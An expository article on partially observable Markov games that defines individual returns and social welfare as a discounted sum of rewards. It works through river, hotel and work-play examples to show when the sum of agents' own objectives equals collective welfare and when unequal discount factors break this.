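# Social welfare as a discounted sum of rewards in partially observable Markov games, and when individual and collective optimisation coincide

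## Agents, partial observations and individual returns

A partially observable Markov game is a mathematical model of several agents acting in a shared, changing environment. Each agent sees only part of the environment and receives its own reward. The model is a standard setting for multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies programs that learn from rewards by trial and error while interacting with one another. The fully observable version is called a stochastic game, and *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* lists advertising, pricing and fisheries among the applications of stochastic games.

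The model defines an objective for each agent but not for the group. Social welfare is usually defined as the sum of all the agents' discounted rewards. Whether agents who each pursue their own reward also achieve a high total depends on which agents affect which others.

"Stochastic game" and "Markov game" are usually two names for the same model. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the version in which every player sees the whole situation. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed the same model for learning agents because single-agent theory then assumed an environment with no other agents that adapt. He defined it for any number of agents but solved only two-player games with exactly opposed interests. Hansen,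 Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, treated the version with partial observations.

### The pieces of the model

A partially observable Markov game consists of the following.

- A set of agents, numbered 1 to n.
- A set of states. The state s_t is the condition of the environment at step t, and a starting distribution gives the probability of each state at step 0.
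- A set of actions for each agent. The actions that all agents take at one step form the joint action a_t.
- A transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ when the agents take joint action a in state s.
- An observation function Z(o | s′, a), the probability that the agents receive the observations o = (o_1, …, o_n) when joint action a has led to state s′. Agent i receives only o_i.
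- A reward function R_i(s, a) for each agent i. The reward that agent i collects at step t is r_i,t.
- A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, by which a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay.

The transition function is Markov, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and joint action. Each agent has its own reward function, so two agents may receive different rewards from the same event. Each reward may also depend on all agents' actions.

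In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the environment first draws a starting state and sends each agent an observation. Then, at every step, each agent picks an action, the environment draws the next state, and each agent receives a new observation and a reward, then adds what it has learned to its own record.

How much an agent sees varies from game to game. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built two video games in which five players collect apples on a grid. Each player sees only a 15-by-15 window centred on itself, but the rest of the grid is still part of the state, and events there can determine how many apples grow back.

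### Why a policy needs a memory

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent knows. The probabilities matter because a predictable agent loses in some games. In Littman's example of rock, paper, scissors, an opponent can consistently beat any fixed choice.

When an agent sees the state and the other agents act on the state alone, it can ignore the past without loss, because the state contains everything relevant to the future. Under partial observation, several states may be consistent with the latest observation. Earlier observations can help tell them apart, and so can the agent's own past actions, because they influenced the current state. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, therefore defines agent i's policy π_i on its whole history of observations and actions, h_i,t = (o_i,0, a_i,0, …, a_i,t−1, o_i,t), as does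 Murphy.

A lone agent can compress this history into a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and act on it without any loss. An example from Garrido-Merchán shows why this fails when there is a second agent. A victim is trapped behind either the left or the right door, with equal probability. Two rescuers each get a private signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time, and each then enters one door. Both score 10 if they both choose the correct door and −10 if they both choose the wrong one. Let both score −20 if they choose different doors.

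A rescuer whose signal points left believes with probability 0.8 that the victim is behind the left door. If her partner always enters the right door, going left splits them for certain and gives −20, while going right gives 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 on average, so she should go right. If her partner follows his own signal, going left gives −0.4 on average and going right −13.6, so she should go left. Her belief about the victim is the same in both cases, but her best choice changes with her partner's behaviour, which in the second case depends on a signal she never saw.

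An agent therefore needs a joint belief over the state and her partner's history. Her partner needs a joint belief over the state and her history, which depends on her beliefs about him, and so on. Garrido-Merchán concludes that in general no finite summary of an agent's history is sufficient.

Private information also limits what the two rescuers can achieve together. A planner who saw both signals would average 6.0 points. No pair of separate policies can average more than 0, which the rescuers get by ignoring their signals and always entering the same door. If the penalty for splitting up were only 2, following the signals would be the best plan and would average 5.36.

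The number of possible policies grows quickly with the length of the history they can depend on. With two actions and two possible observations per step, an agent has 2^7 = 128 deterministic policies over three steps, and two such agents have 16,384 pairs of them. Perhaps for this reason, some definitions are narrower. Hughes and colleagues define each policy as a function of the current observation alone, as does *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025). The choice affects any later claim that a policy is "best", because the best memoryless policy can do worse than one that uses the history. From here on, policies may use the full history.

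### The individual return

A joint policy π = (π_1, …, π_n) assigns one policy to every agent. Together with the model it settles the probability of every possible course of events, and so it settles how much each agent can expect to collect. The individual return of agent i is

J_i(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t r_i,t],

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, … and E is the expectation over everything random: the starting state, the transitions, the observations and the agents' own choices. Unless stated otherwise, J_i is what agent i tries to maximise.

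J_i depends on the whole joint policy π, although agent i controls only π_i. Other agents can change its return directly, through a reward that depends on their actions, or indirectly, through the state. The influence is clearly indirect in Ye and colleagues' Minecraft-like world, where each agent earns points only for its own achievements, but when an agent used a crafting table, the table was its own less than 10% of the time. Writing the return as J_i(π_i, π_-i) separates agent i's policy from π_-i, the policies of all other agents.

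Under partial observation, an agent's policy can respond only to what the agent has observed, but the rewards summed in its return depend on the true states, including those that no agent observed.

The discount factor γ can be interpreted as a preference for early rewards, and a small γ puts nearly all the weight on the next few steps. Littman offers a second interpretation, in which γ is the probability that the game continues after each move. If play stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, it reaches step t with probability γ^t, and the expected undiscounted sum of rewards is exactly J_i. Littman used this in his tests on a toy soccer game, where he simulated γ = 0.9 by giving every step a 0.1 chance of ending in a draw. This interpretation is also close to the model's origin, since play in Shapley's games ends with probability 1, according to *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*.

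Keeping γ below 1 also keeps returns finite when rewards are bounded. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, no return exceeds R/(1 − γ) in absolute value. Littman points out that some Markov games have no optimal strategy without discounting, because an agent can benefit from postponing a risky action forever.

### Best response and Nash equilibrium

When the other agents' policies π_-i are fixed, a best response of agent i is a policy π_i that maximises J_i(π_i, π_-i). Finding one is a single-agent problem, because the other agents are then part of agent i's environment. Garrido-Merchán gives the exact form of this problem. If the others act on the current state alone and agent i sees that state, it faces an ordinary Markov decision process, the basic one-agent model of reinforcement learning. If the others act on memories that agent i cannot see, those memories become part of the hidden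 state.

All of this holds only while the other agents keep their policies fixed. When all agents learn at the same time, each agent's environment changes as the others update their policies, and the guarantees of single-agent learning no longer apply.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others. In symbols, π is a Nash equilibrium if

J_i(π′_i, π_-i) ≤ J_i(π_i, π_-i)

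for every agent i and every alternative policy π′_i. No agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Two agents who changed together might both gain, and the definition does not exclude this. A game may also have several equilibria with quite different returns. (Games in which agents gain individually by acting in ways that leave the group worse off go by the name of social dilemmas.)

An equilibrium always exists in discounted games with finitely many states and actions in which every agent sees the state. Shapley proved this for two players with opposed rewards, and Fink and Takahashi each proved it for arbitrary rewards in 1964. Their theorems do not cover games with private observations. But if such a game has a fixed last step, one can unroll it into a finite tree of possible histories. Murphy notes that any such tree converts into a one-shot game in which each player picks a whole policy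 at the outset. By Nash's 1950 theorem, that game has an equilibrium, though agents may have to randomise.

### Special cases by reward structure

The reward functions so far have been arbitrary, which makes the game general-sum. *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* defines a general-sum game as one in which the agents' rewards "can sum to any number". The rewards may agree, conflict, or agree in some states and conflict in others. Restricting the reward functions gives several better-known models.

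| Rewards | Name under partial observation | Relation between the returns |
|---|---|---|
| One agent only | Partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) | There is only J_1 |
| The same reward for all | Decentralised POMDP | J_1 = J_2 = … = J_n |
| Two agents, R_2 = −R_1 | Zero-sum game | J_1 + J_2 = 0 |
| No restriction | General-sum game | None in general |

With one agent, a best response is an optimal policy. When several agents share a reward, there is still only one return to maximise, so we can look for the best joint policy, as in the rescuers' problem. Any best joint policy is also a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that could raise its own return by deviating would raise everyone's, and the joint policy would not be the best. The converse is false, and Garrido-Merchán shows that a shared-reward game can have equilibria arbitrarily far below the optimum.

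In a zero-sum game one agent's gain is the other's loss. If both see the state, Shapley's theorem gives such a game a single value. The first player can guarantee at least that much against any opponent, and the second can prevent the first from getting more. Littman acknowledged that studying only this case leaves no room for cooperation. The remaining general-sum games allow neither simplification. Different joint policies suit different agents, so "the best joint policy" has no meaning unless we specify for whom it is best.

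### The river example

Two users share a river. At each step the upstream user chooses to work fast, for a reward of 3, or carefully, for a reward of 2. The water downstream starts clean. At each later step it is dirty if the upstream user worked fast at the previous step, and clean otherwise. The downstream user has no choices and earns 4 at each step when the water is clean and 0 when it is dirty. The upstream user cannot see the water downstream.

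The model has two agents and two states, clean and dirty. The upstream user has two actions, fast and careful, and the downstream user has only one. Transitions are deterministic. The upstream user's observation is blank at every step, so a policy based only on the current observation must choose between fast and careful with the same probabilities each time. A policy with memory could alternate between them, and an upstream user who knew the rules could work out the state of the water from the last action taken.

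With γ = 0.9, the weights of successive steps are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which sum to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The table shows two policies of the upstream user, always careful and always fast.

| Step | Weight | Careful: upstream | Careful: downstream | Fast: upstream | Fast: downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Every later step | 7.29 in all | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
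| Return | | 20 | 40 | 30 | 4 |

If the upstream user is always careful, the returns are 2 × 10 = 20 upstream and 4 × 10 = 40 downstream. If the upstream user is always fast, the upstream return is 3 × 10 = 30. The downstream user then earns 4 at step 0, while the water is still clean, and nothing afterwards, so the downstream return is 4.

The game is general-sum because the two rewards differ and their total at a single step can be 7, 6, 3 or 2, depending on the water and the action. The upstream user's reward depends only on its own action, and working fast earns it one unit more per step than working carefully. Always working fast is therefore its only best response. Since the downstream user has nothing to decide, this is also the only Nash equilibrium, with returns of 30 upstream and 4 downstream. A clear view of the water downstream would not change this equilibrium.

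## Collective welfare as a discounted total of rewards

In the river example, fast work suits the upstream user and careful work suits the downstream user. To say which is better for the two users together, we need a measure of collective welfare. The usual one is the expected discounted total of all rewards:

W(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t Σ_i r_i,t].

The inner sum adds the rewards of all agents at step t, and the outer sum adds these totals over time with the weights γ^t. If the upstream user is always careful, the two users earn 2 + 4 = 6 together at every step, so W = 6 × 10 = 60. If the upstream user always works fast, they earn 3 + 4 = 7 at step 0 and 3 at every later step, so W = 7 + 3 × 9 = 34. (With one discount factor for everyone, W is also the sum of the individual returns, here 20 + 40 and 30 + 4.)

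### The choices in the formula

Because W is an expectation, it assigns the same value to a joint policy that always yields a total of 50 and to one that yields 100 or 0 with equal probability. A planner who would accept a lower average to avoid bad outcomes needs a different measure.

Discounting applies to harms as well as benefits, so the discount factor affects how much one agent's later loss counts against another agent's earlier gain. Working fast for one step increases the upstream user's reward by 1 now and reduces the downstream user's reward by 4 one step later, which changes W by 1 − 4γ. At γ = 0.9, W falls by 2.6. If γ were below 1/4, W would rise, and always working fast would maximise it, although the downstream user would still lose four units for every unit gained upstream.

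It makes no difference whether we add the agents' rewards or average them, because the number of agents is fixed. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that the two rules can disagree only when the number of individuals varies.

Because the weights are equal, a unit of reward adds the same amount to W whoever receives it, so returns of 30 and 30 are no better than 60 and 0. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthy person and a stranger who needs a kidney. Someone who cares only about the total might conclude that the healthy person should donate, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses.

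### Comparing one agent's rewards with another's

Adding agents' rewards makes sense only if they are in comparable units. The apple is an obvious unit when all agents collect apples, but in general there is none, and we cannot infer one from the agents' choices.

If we multiply the upstream user's rewards by ten, fast work earns 30 and careful work 20. The upstream user still prefers fast work, so the Nash equilibrium stays the same. But always careful now gives W = 200 + 40 = 240 and always fast gives W = 300 + 4 = 304, so always fast becomes the best policy for the group, as it does for any multiplier above 3.6. Garrido-Merchán notes that a standard game theory textbook starts from each player's preferences and treats payoffs as one way to represent them, whereas his own models fix the representation at the start. The choice of representation doesn't affect the equilibria in this example,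 but it greatly affects W.

Adding a constant c to one agent's reward at every step doesn't change how W ranks joint policies, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to W under all of them. So to use W, we must compare gains and losses across agents, but we don't need to say which agent is better off overall.

One possible response to the problem is to rescale each agent's return before summing, so that its worst possible value is 0 and its best is 1. Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism, and Mongin and Pivato mention several axiomatic arguments for it. In the river example, however, it ranks all policies equally. The upstream return ranges from 20 to 30 and the downstream return from 4 to 40, and each unit gained upstream lowers the downstream return by 3.6. A policy that raises the upstream return by some fraction of its range therefore lowers the downstream return by the same fraction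 of its own range, so the rescaled total is always 1.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The main argument for adding individuals' utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he conceded that the naive idea of welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities had not withstood criticism. He then derived a weighted sum from premises that do not mention addition.

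His theorem is about lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. A joint policy in a Markov game produces a lottery over courses of events. Mongin and Pivato state the theorem with three premises.

- Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. This means that the individual acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function U_i. Agents in a Markov game do so by construction, with the discounted sum of their own rewards as U_i.
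- The preferences of a social observer, whoever is judging collective welfare, satisfy the same axioms.
- The observer respects unanimity. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If at least one individual prefers p to q and nobody prefers q to p, the observer prefers p. This is the Pareto principle.

It follows that the observer ranks lotteries by

W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + … + a_nU_n(p) + b,

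where the weights a_i are positive.

By the Pareto principle, the observer is indifferent between any two lotteries that give every individual the same expected utility, so the observer's valuation depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin toss decides between two lotteries, each individual's expected utility is the average of its values under the two lotteries. By the second premise, the same is true of the observer's valuation. Only a weighted sum plus a constant preserves averages in this way. Since the observer must prefer a lottery that benefits one individual and harms nobody, we can take the weights to be positive.

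The theorem does not determine the weights. Mongin and Pivato report that Harsanyi acknowledged this in 1955 and accepted that different observers might use different ones. The weights also depend on the scale of each U_i. If we multiply the upstream user's rewards by ten and divide its weight by ten, the ranking stays the same. Using equal weights in W therefore adds the assumption that the rewards are already in comparable units.

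Harsanyi's second argument seems to supply equal weights. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of being each member of society, with that member's preferences. If this observer maximises expected utility, they maximise the average of everyone's utilities, with weight 1/n on each. But Mongin and Pivato object that these weights mean nothing until we fix the scale of each utility function, since we could halve U_i, double its weight and get the same ranking. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, but accepts that Harsanyi's theorems support at most a weighted sum of well-being.

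### Objections to the theorem

Amartya Sen objected that U_i may not measure welfare. Suppose someone prefers a certain $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Then U(500) − U(0) is larger than U(1000) − U(500). This inequality only restates the choice between gambles, so it doesn't show that the first $500 does the person more good than the second. If U is positive, its cube represents the same preferences, though no longer as an expected value. If a person's true welfare were the cube of U, the sum of the U_i would not be total welfare.

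Harsanyi replied that someone who evaluates policies by a weighted sum of the U_i but refuses to call them welfare is a utilitarian in disguise. Greaves defends him differently, arguing that the dispute is about words. Before modern decision theory, she says, terms like "well-being" did not refer to a particular numerical scale, so Harsanyi did not confuse U_i with some other well-defined quantity. Mongin and Pivato agree that the axioms alone do not make U_i a measure of welfare, but point out that further axioms might. They add that some critics show only that U_i might not measure welfare, then conclude that it does not.

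In a Markov game, W adds up the same rewards that the agents are trying to maximise. Whether those rewards reflect anything good for the agents, or for the people they act for, depends on how the designer chose them.

Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. In his example, two plans give rewards to two people, A and B, after a fair coin toss. Under the first, A gets 1 and B gets 0 if the coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Under the second, A gets 1 and B gets 0 either way. The total is always 1, so the plans are equally good when judged by the sum. Diamond thought the first was better because it gives B a fair chance, and concluded that the social observer should not maximise expected utility. Mongin and Pivato mention a similar example from Mark Machina, in which a mother with one present and two children would rather draw lots than choose which child gets it.

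Harsanyi answered that social judgements should meet the same standards of rationality as individual ones. Sen pointed out that this begs the question, because the dispute is about what those standards are. Harsanyi's better reply was that A and B had already faced a "great lottery of life", in which either could have been born into the other's position, so they didn't need a second lottery. This reply works only if lotteries over who one is obey the same axioms as lotteries over what happens, and other economists have rejected that.

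Diamond's example also raises a problem for egalitarians. Suppose an observer thinks it equally good for either person to be the one who gets 1, and judges a plan by its outcome in each state. This observer is also indifferent between the plans, even if we don't assume expected utility. Someone who cares about equality therefore has to decide whether equal chances matter or only equal results.

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show that if two individuals form their own probabilities and have different utilities, the theorem's premises generally contradict each other unless the probabilities coincide.

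Private observations can also make unanimity misleading. In one of their examples, three states have probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. A learns that the third state is not the true one, and B learns the same about the first. Option g pays each of them 100 in the first and third states and nothing in the second, while g′ pays each of them 100 only in the second. Both agents prefer g, because each now expects about 96 from g and 4 from g′. But their observations together imply that the second state is the true one, where g pays nothing. W does not depend on the agents' beliefs, because it uses the model's probabilities from the start and counts the rewards the agents receive in the true state.

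### The minimum and the product

Those who reject the sum have several alternatives. The table gives the returns of two agents under three joint policies.

| Joint policy | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 1 | 21 | **22** | 1 | 21 |
| Middle | 5 | 12 | 17 | 5 | **60** |
| Even | 7 | 8 | 15 | **7** | 56 |

Each criterion selects a different policy. Multiplying agent 1's returns by ten changes the sum's choice to the even policy (78, against 62 and 31) and the minimum's choice to the middle policy, but the product is still highest for the middle policy. The product's choice does depend on where zero is. Adding 10 to each of agent 1's returns changes the products to 231, 180 and 136, so the lopsided policy then has the highest product, while the sum's choice stays the same. The product therefore needs no common unit, but it requires a meaningful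 zero and makes little sense when returns can be negative.

Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, require a fair welfare function to have three properties. Its value should not depend on which individual gets which return. It should increase when a change benefits someone and harms nobody. It should also increase when a better-off individual transfers some return to a worse-off one, if the transfer is smaller than the gap between them. The sum has the first two properties but not the third, since a transfer leaves the total unchanged. The minimum lacks the second, because it is the same for returns of 7 and 8 as for 7 and 80. A refinement called leximin has the second property because it breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off individuals.

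One family of welfare functions connects all of these. Each function in it is the sum of U(J_i) over the agents, where U(x) = x^(1−α)/(1−α), or log x when α = 1. With α = 0 this is the ordinary sum. With α = 1 it ranks policies the same way as the product, a criterion known as proportional fairness. As α grows, it approaches leximin. In the table, the lopsided policy scores highest with α = 0, the middle one with α = 1 and the even one with α = 2.

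In the river example, always working carefully maximises the sum and the product, but not the minimum. The upstream user is the worse-off user under careful work and gets 20. If the upstream user instead works fast with probability 0.435 at each step, both users get about 24.3 each, but total welfare is about 11 units lower.

### Expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns

If the welfare function is non-linear, we also have to choose whether to apply it to the agents' expected returns, or to apply it to their returns in each possible outcome and then take the expectation. For a weighted sum the order makes no difference, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. For other functions the two orders can have different optima. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) studies this choice for agents whose rewards have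 several components, such as time and money, and the same mathematics applies to combining the returns of several agents.

Mongin and Pivato give an example where welfare is the sum of the square roots of two agents' returns, and a fair coin flip determines which agent gets the larger return.

| Plan | Returns in either case | Expected return of each agent | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
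|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 9 and 81 | 45 | 13.42 | 12 |
| m′ | 25 and 64 | 44.5 | 13.34 | 13 |

Plan m has higher expected returns, and both agents would choose it beforehand, but plan m′ leads to more equal outcomes. Rădulescu and colleagues recommend comparing expected returns when the agents will carry out the policy many times and care about their average return, and comparing outcomes when a single run matters.

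### Systems that optimise something other than the sum

According to Zimmer and colleagues, cooperative learning agents usually maximise either the sum of their individual rewards or a single shared reward. Some recent systems use other objectives.

Xu and colleagues trained agents for proportional fairness in CleanUp, a game in which seven agents collect apples that stop growing unless some agents clean a river. The objective adds the logarithms of the agents' expected returns from a given starting position, then averages these sums over starting positions. If an agent starts far from the apples, the logarithm is therefore applied to its expected return from that position, not to an average that includes better starts.

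By the end of training, these agents were collecting about 120 apples per episode, and all seven had similar shares. Agents trained on the sum collected about 40, nearly all of which went to two of them. Each apple is a reward, so agents that maximised the sum would have collected at least as many as the other group, apart from the effect of discounting. The lower total therefore reflects a failure of training and is not evidence against the sum as a measure of welfare. Xu and colleagues think the agents became stuck in poor policies because each one's learning signal included many rewards it had not caused. They tested only this one game.

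Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, trained a language model by scoring each reply for the user's welfare and for the model's, then rewarding the square root of the product of the two scores. They preferred the product to a sum because it falls to zero if either score does, and because it gives more credit for improving the lower score. Half of the user's score was for the quality of the answer, and the rest was for keeping the reply and its reasoning short. The model's score combined answer quality, length and the quality of its game-theoretic reasoning. The researchers thus decided what counts as the model's "welfare", as they would have had to with any formula for combining the two scores. Their motivating example compares payoffs of 1 each with payoffs of 3 each, and since the sum and the product both favour the second, it gives no reason to prefer the product.

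### The sum and Pareto optimality

A joint policy is Pareto optimal if no other joint policy gives some agent a higher return without giving another a lower one. Any joint policy that maximises W is Pareto optimal, because a policy that gave one agent more and no agent less would have a higher total. The same argument works for any weighted sum of the agents' returns with positive weights.

A Pareto-optimal policy does not always maximise welfare. In the river example, always working fast is Pareto optimal because any other policy gives the upstream user less than 30, but its welfare is 34, compared with 60 for careful work. Every policy in this example is Pareto optimal, since the upstream user can leave the water clean more often only by giving up some of its own reward. Pareto optimality alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one policy over another.

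Even with unequal weights, a Pareto-optimal policy need not maximise any weighted sum. The middle policy in the table of three joint policies is an example. It matches or beats the lopsided policy only if agent 1's weight is at least 2.25 times agent 2's, and it matches or beats the even policy only if the ratio is at most 2. This is why Rădulescu and colleagues distinguish the set of Pareto-optimal policies from the possibly smaller set needed to include an optimal policy for every weighted sum.

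Randomising can close this gap. If the agents play the lopsided policy with probability 0.32 and the even one otherwise, their expected returns are 5.08 and 12.16, both higher than under the middle policy. To randomise together, they must both observe the same random signal before they start, and agents with only private observations may not have one.

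## When the total equals the sum of the agents' own objectives

Under fairly mild assumptions, social welfare W equals the sum of the individual returns J_i that the agents try to maximise:

W(π) = J_1(π) + … + J_n(π) for every joint policy π.

### The proof

Suppose there are finitely many agents, no reward exceeds R in absolute value, and everyone discounts at the same γ below 1. Up to some step T, the discounted rewards form a table with one row per agent and one column per step. Adding by columns or by rows gives the same total:

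Σ_{t≤T} γ^t Σ_i r_i,t = Σ_i Σ_{t≤T} γ^t r_i,t.

As T grows, each row's sum converges, because the steps after T contribute at most γ^(T+1)R/(1 − γ) in absolute value. With only n rows, the total converges to the sum of the row limits, so the equality also holds for the infinite game. The expectation of a finite sum of bounded quantities is the sum of their expectations, even if the quantities depend on one another. Therefore

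W(π) = E[Σ_i Σ_t γ^t r_i,t] = Σ_i E[Σ_t γ^t r_i,t] = Σ_i J_i(π).

Without discounting, the argument can fail. If one agent gains 1 and another loses 1 at every step forever, the total is 0 at every step, but the individual sums are +∞ and −∞, whose sum is undefined.

The proof holds however much the agents influence one another. Agent i's reward may depend on everyone's past and present actions, because every J_i in the formula uses the same joint policy. In the river example, switching from careful to fast work adds 10 to the upstream return and subtracts 36 from the downstream return, so W and the sum of the returns both fall by 26. Influence does affect which policy the agents will choose, since the upstream user considers only its own gain of 10.

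Some researchers define welfare as the sum of the agents' own returns, as *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) does, so the two are equal by definition. But if the agents' objectives differ in certain ways, their sum does not equal the discounted total of all rewards, and the two quantities can rank joint policies differently.

### Unequal discount factors

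Suppose the upstream user still discounts at 0.9 but the downstream user discounts at 0.2. Under careful work, the downstream user's own objective falls from 40 to 4/(1 − 0.2) = 5. Under fast work it is still 4, because the only downstream reward comes at step 0, which is not discounted.

| Policy | Upstream objective (0.9) | Downstream objective (0.2) | Sum of own objectives | Welfare discounted at 0.9 |
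|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 20 | 5 | 25 | **60** |
| Always fast | 30 | 4 | **34** | 34 |

The sum of the agents' own objectives is higher for fast work, while welfare discounted at 0.9 is higher for careful work. Choosing between them means deciding whether the downstream user's impatience should count. There is a case for respecting it if it is a considered preference, but little reason to base the value of next year's clean water on it if it is a setting someone chose to make a learning algorithm stable.

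Unequal discount factors also make the agents' relative weights change over time. At step t, a unit of reward has weight 0.9^t for the upstream user and 0.2^t for the downstream user, so the downstream user's relative weight is (2/9)^t, which falls to about 1% after three steps.

The best action can therefore depend on the time step. If the downstream user discounts at 0.5, working fast at step t adds 0.9^t to the upstream objective and subtracts 4 × 0.5^(t+1) from the downstream one. The gain is 1 and the loss is 2 at step 0, and the gain is 0.9 and the loss is 1 at step 1. From step 2 onwards, the gain is larger than the loss. The sum of the users' own objectives is highest when the upstream user works carefully for the first two steps and fast from then on. That plan gives a total of 35.1, compared with 34 for always working fast and 28 for always working carefully.

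### The hotel example

In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) study this problem for a single decision-maker acting for several people, called principals. They define welfare as the sum of the principals' payoffs, each discounted by that principal's own discount factor.

In the paper's main example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once. In the year they expand, each loses $1 million instead of earning $3 million, and in every later year each earns $6 million. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. If they wait k years before expanding, the paper's formula for their payoffs simplifies to 9 + 2(2/3)^k for Alice and 4.5 − 2.5(1/3)^k for Bob.

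| Years of waiting | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | **14.11** |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14 |
| Never expand | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Alice would expand immediately and Bob never would, although they receive identical payments. The sum of their objectives is highest if they wait exactly two years. If they already plan to wait k years, adding another year lowers Alice's objective by (2/3)(2/3)^k and raises Bob's by (5/3)(1/3)^k. Each year of delay halves Bob's weight relative to Alice's, so his gain exceeds her loss only if 2^k is below 2.5, which is true for k = 0 and k = 1 but not for any larger k.

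Carrying out this plan requires memory. The hotel is in the same condition every year until it expands, so a rule based only on the current state must treat all those years alike. If the rule is deterministic, the hotel expands at once or never, for a total of 13 or 13.5. Randomising raises the total slightly, to 13.67 if the hotel expands each year with probability 1/4 (the paper attaches this probability to the wrong action) and to 13.68 with the best probability, about 0.19.

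With a common discount factor, a planner who sees the state needs no such memory, because adding everyone's rewards together gives an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has an optimal policy that depends on the state alone. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) shows that such a policy may not exist when the rewards being summed have different discount factors. It also shows that, when states and actions are finite, some optimal policy depends only on the state and the date, and after some point only on the state. Feinberg and Shwartz describe in *Mixed Criteria* how making the date part of the state recovers the standard problem.

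### Replanning

The plan to wait two years works only if the owners keep counting from the original date. If they solve the problem again each year, with both weights reset to 1, they will decide every year to wait two more years, so they will never expand.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives a harsher example, in which one person values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 per day, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Working every day is worth 3. The best plan is to play today and work every day after that, which is worth 3.2. But the same plan is best again tomorrow, so the person keeps putting off work and ends up playing every day, which is worth 1.

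Pitis proves that no ordinary reward function avoids this problem. The theorem assumes that the combined preference maximises expected utility, is indifferent whenever all the individual preferences are, and ranks future options the same way now as it will later. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is then a weighted sum of the individual values, with weights w_1 and w_2 for two individuals. Consistency over time gives the combined preference its own discount factor γ_Σ. Expanding the combined value by one step, first with the individual discount factors and then with γ_Σ, gives w_1γ_1 = w_1γ_Σ and w_2γ_2 = w_2γ_Σ. If both individuals have nonzero weight, their discount factors must therefore be equal. Pitis's solution is to let the reward depend on the past, which requires one extra parameter per objective.

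### Finding the best plan

Restricting the choice to rules without memory can lower welfare, and the best such rule is still hard to find. Bahmani and colleagues show that deciding whether any memoryless rule reaches a given level of welfare is NP-hard, even with two principals who receive the same rewards, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z". The decision process has a state for each literal (a variable or its negation), where the decision-maker chooses between a gain of 1 now followed by losses of 1 forever, and a loss now followed by gains forever. The principals have discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4. The sum of their payoffs is higher with the immediate gain if the choice comes at step 2, but higher with the later gains if it comes at step 3.

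Paths that start from a variable reach a literal at step 2, and paths that start from a clause reach one at step 3. A decision-maker who counts steps can choose correctly each time, but a memoryless rule has to make the same choice at a given literal whichever path led there. The memoryless rule achieves the highest possible welfare only if it can divide the literals between early and late arrivals, which is possible exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies all the clauses.

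Allowing the rule to count steps makes the problem easier. Bahmani and colleagues start with the distant future, where the most patient principal's interests outweigh everyone else's. The long-run plan is therefore whatever suits that principal best, and the next most patient principal settles any ties. They then calculate what each principal would gain or lose from departing from this plan. Delaying a departure by j steps multiplies its effect on principal i's payoff by λ_i^j, where λ_i is that principal's discount factor. The impatient principals' gains shrink fastest, so after some step no departure is worthwhile. The algorithm searches only the steps before that point, working backwards. In the hotel example, the long-run plan is to expand, which is worth 13, and departing from it for two years adds 1.11.

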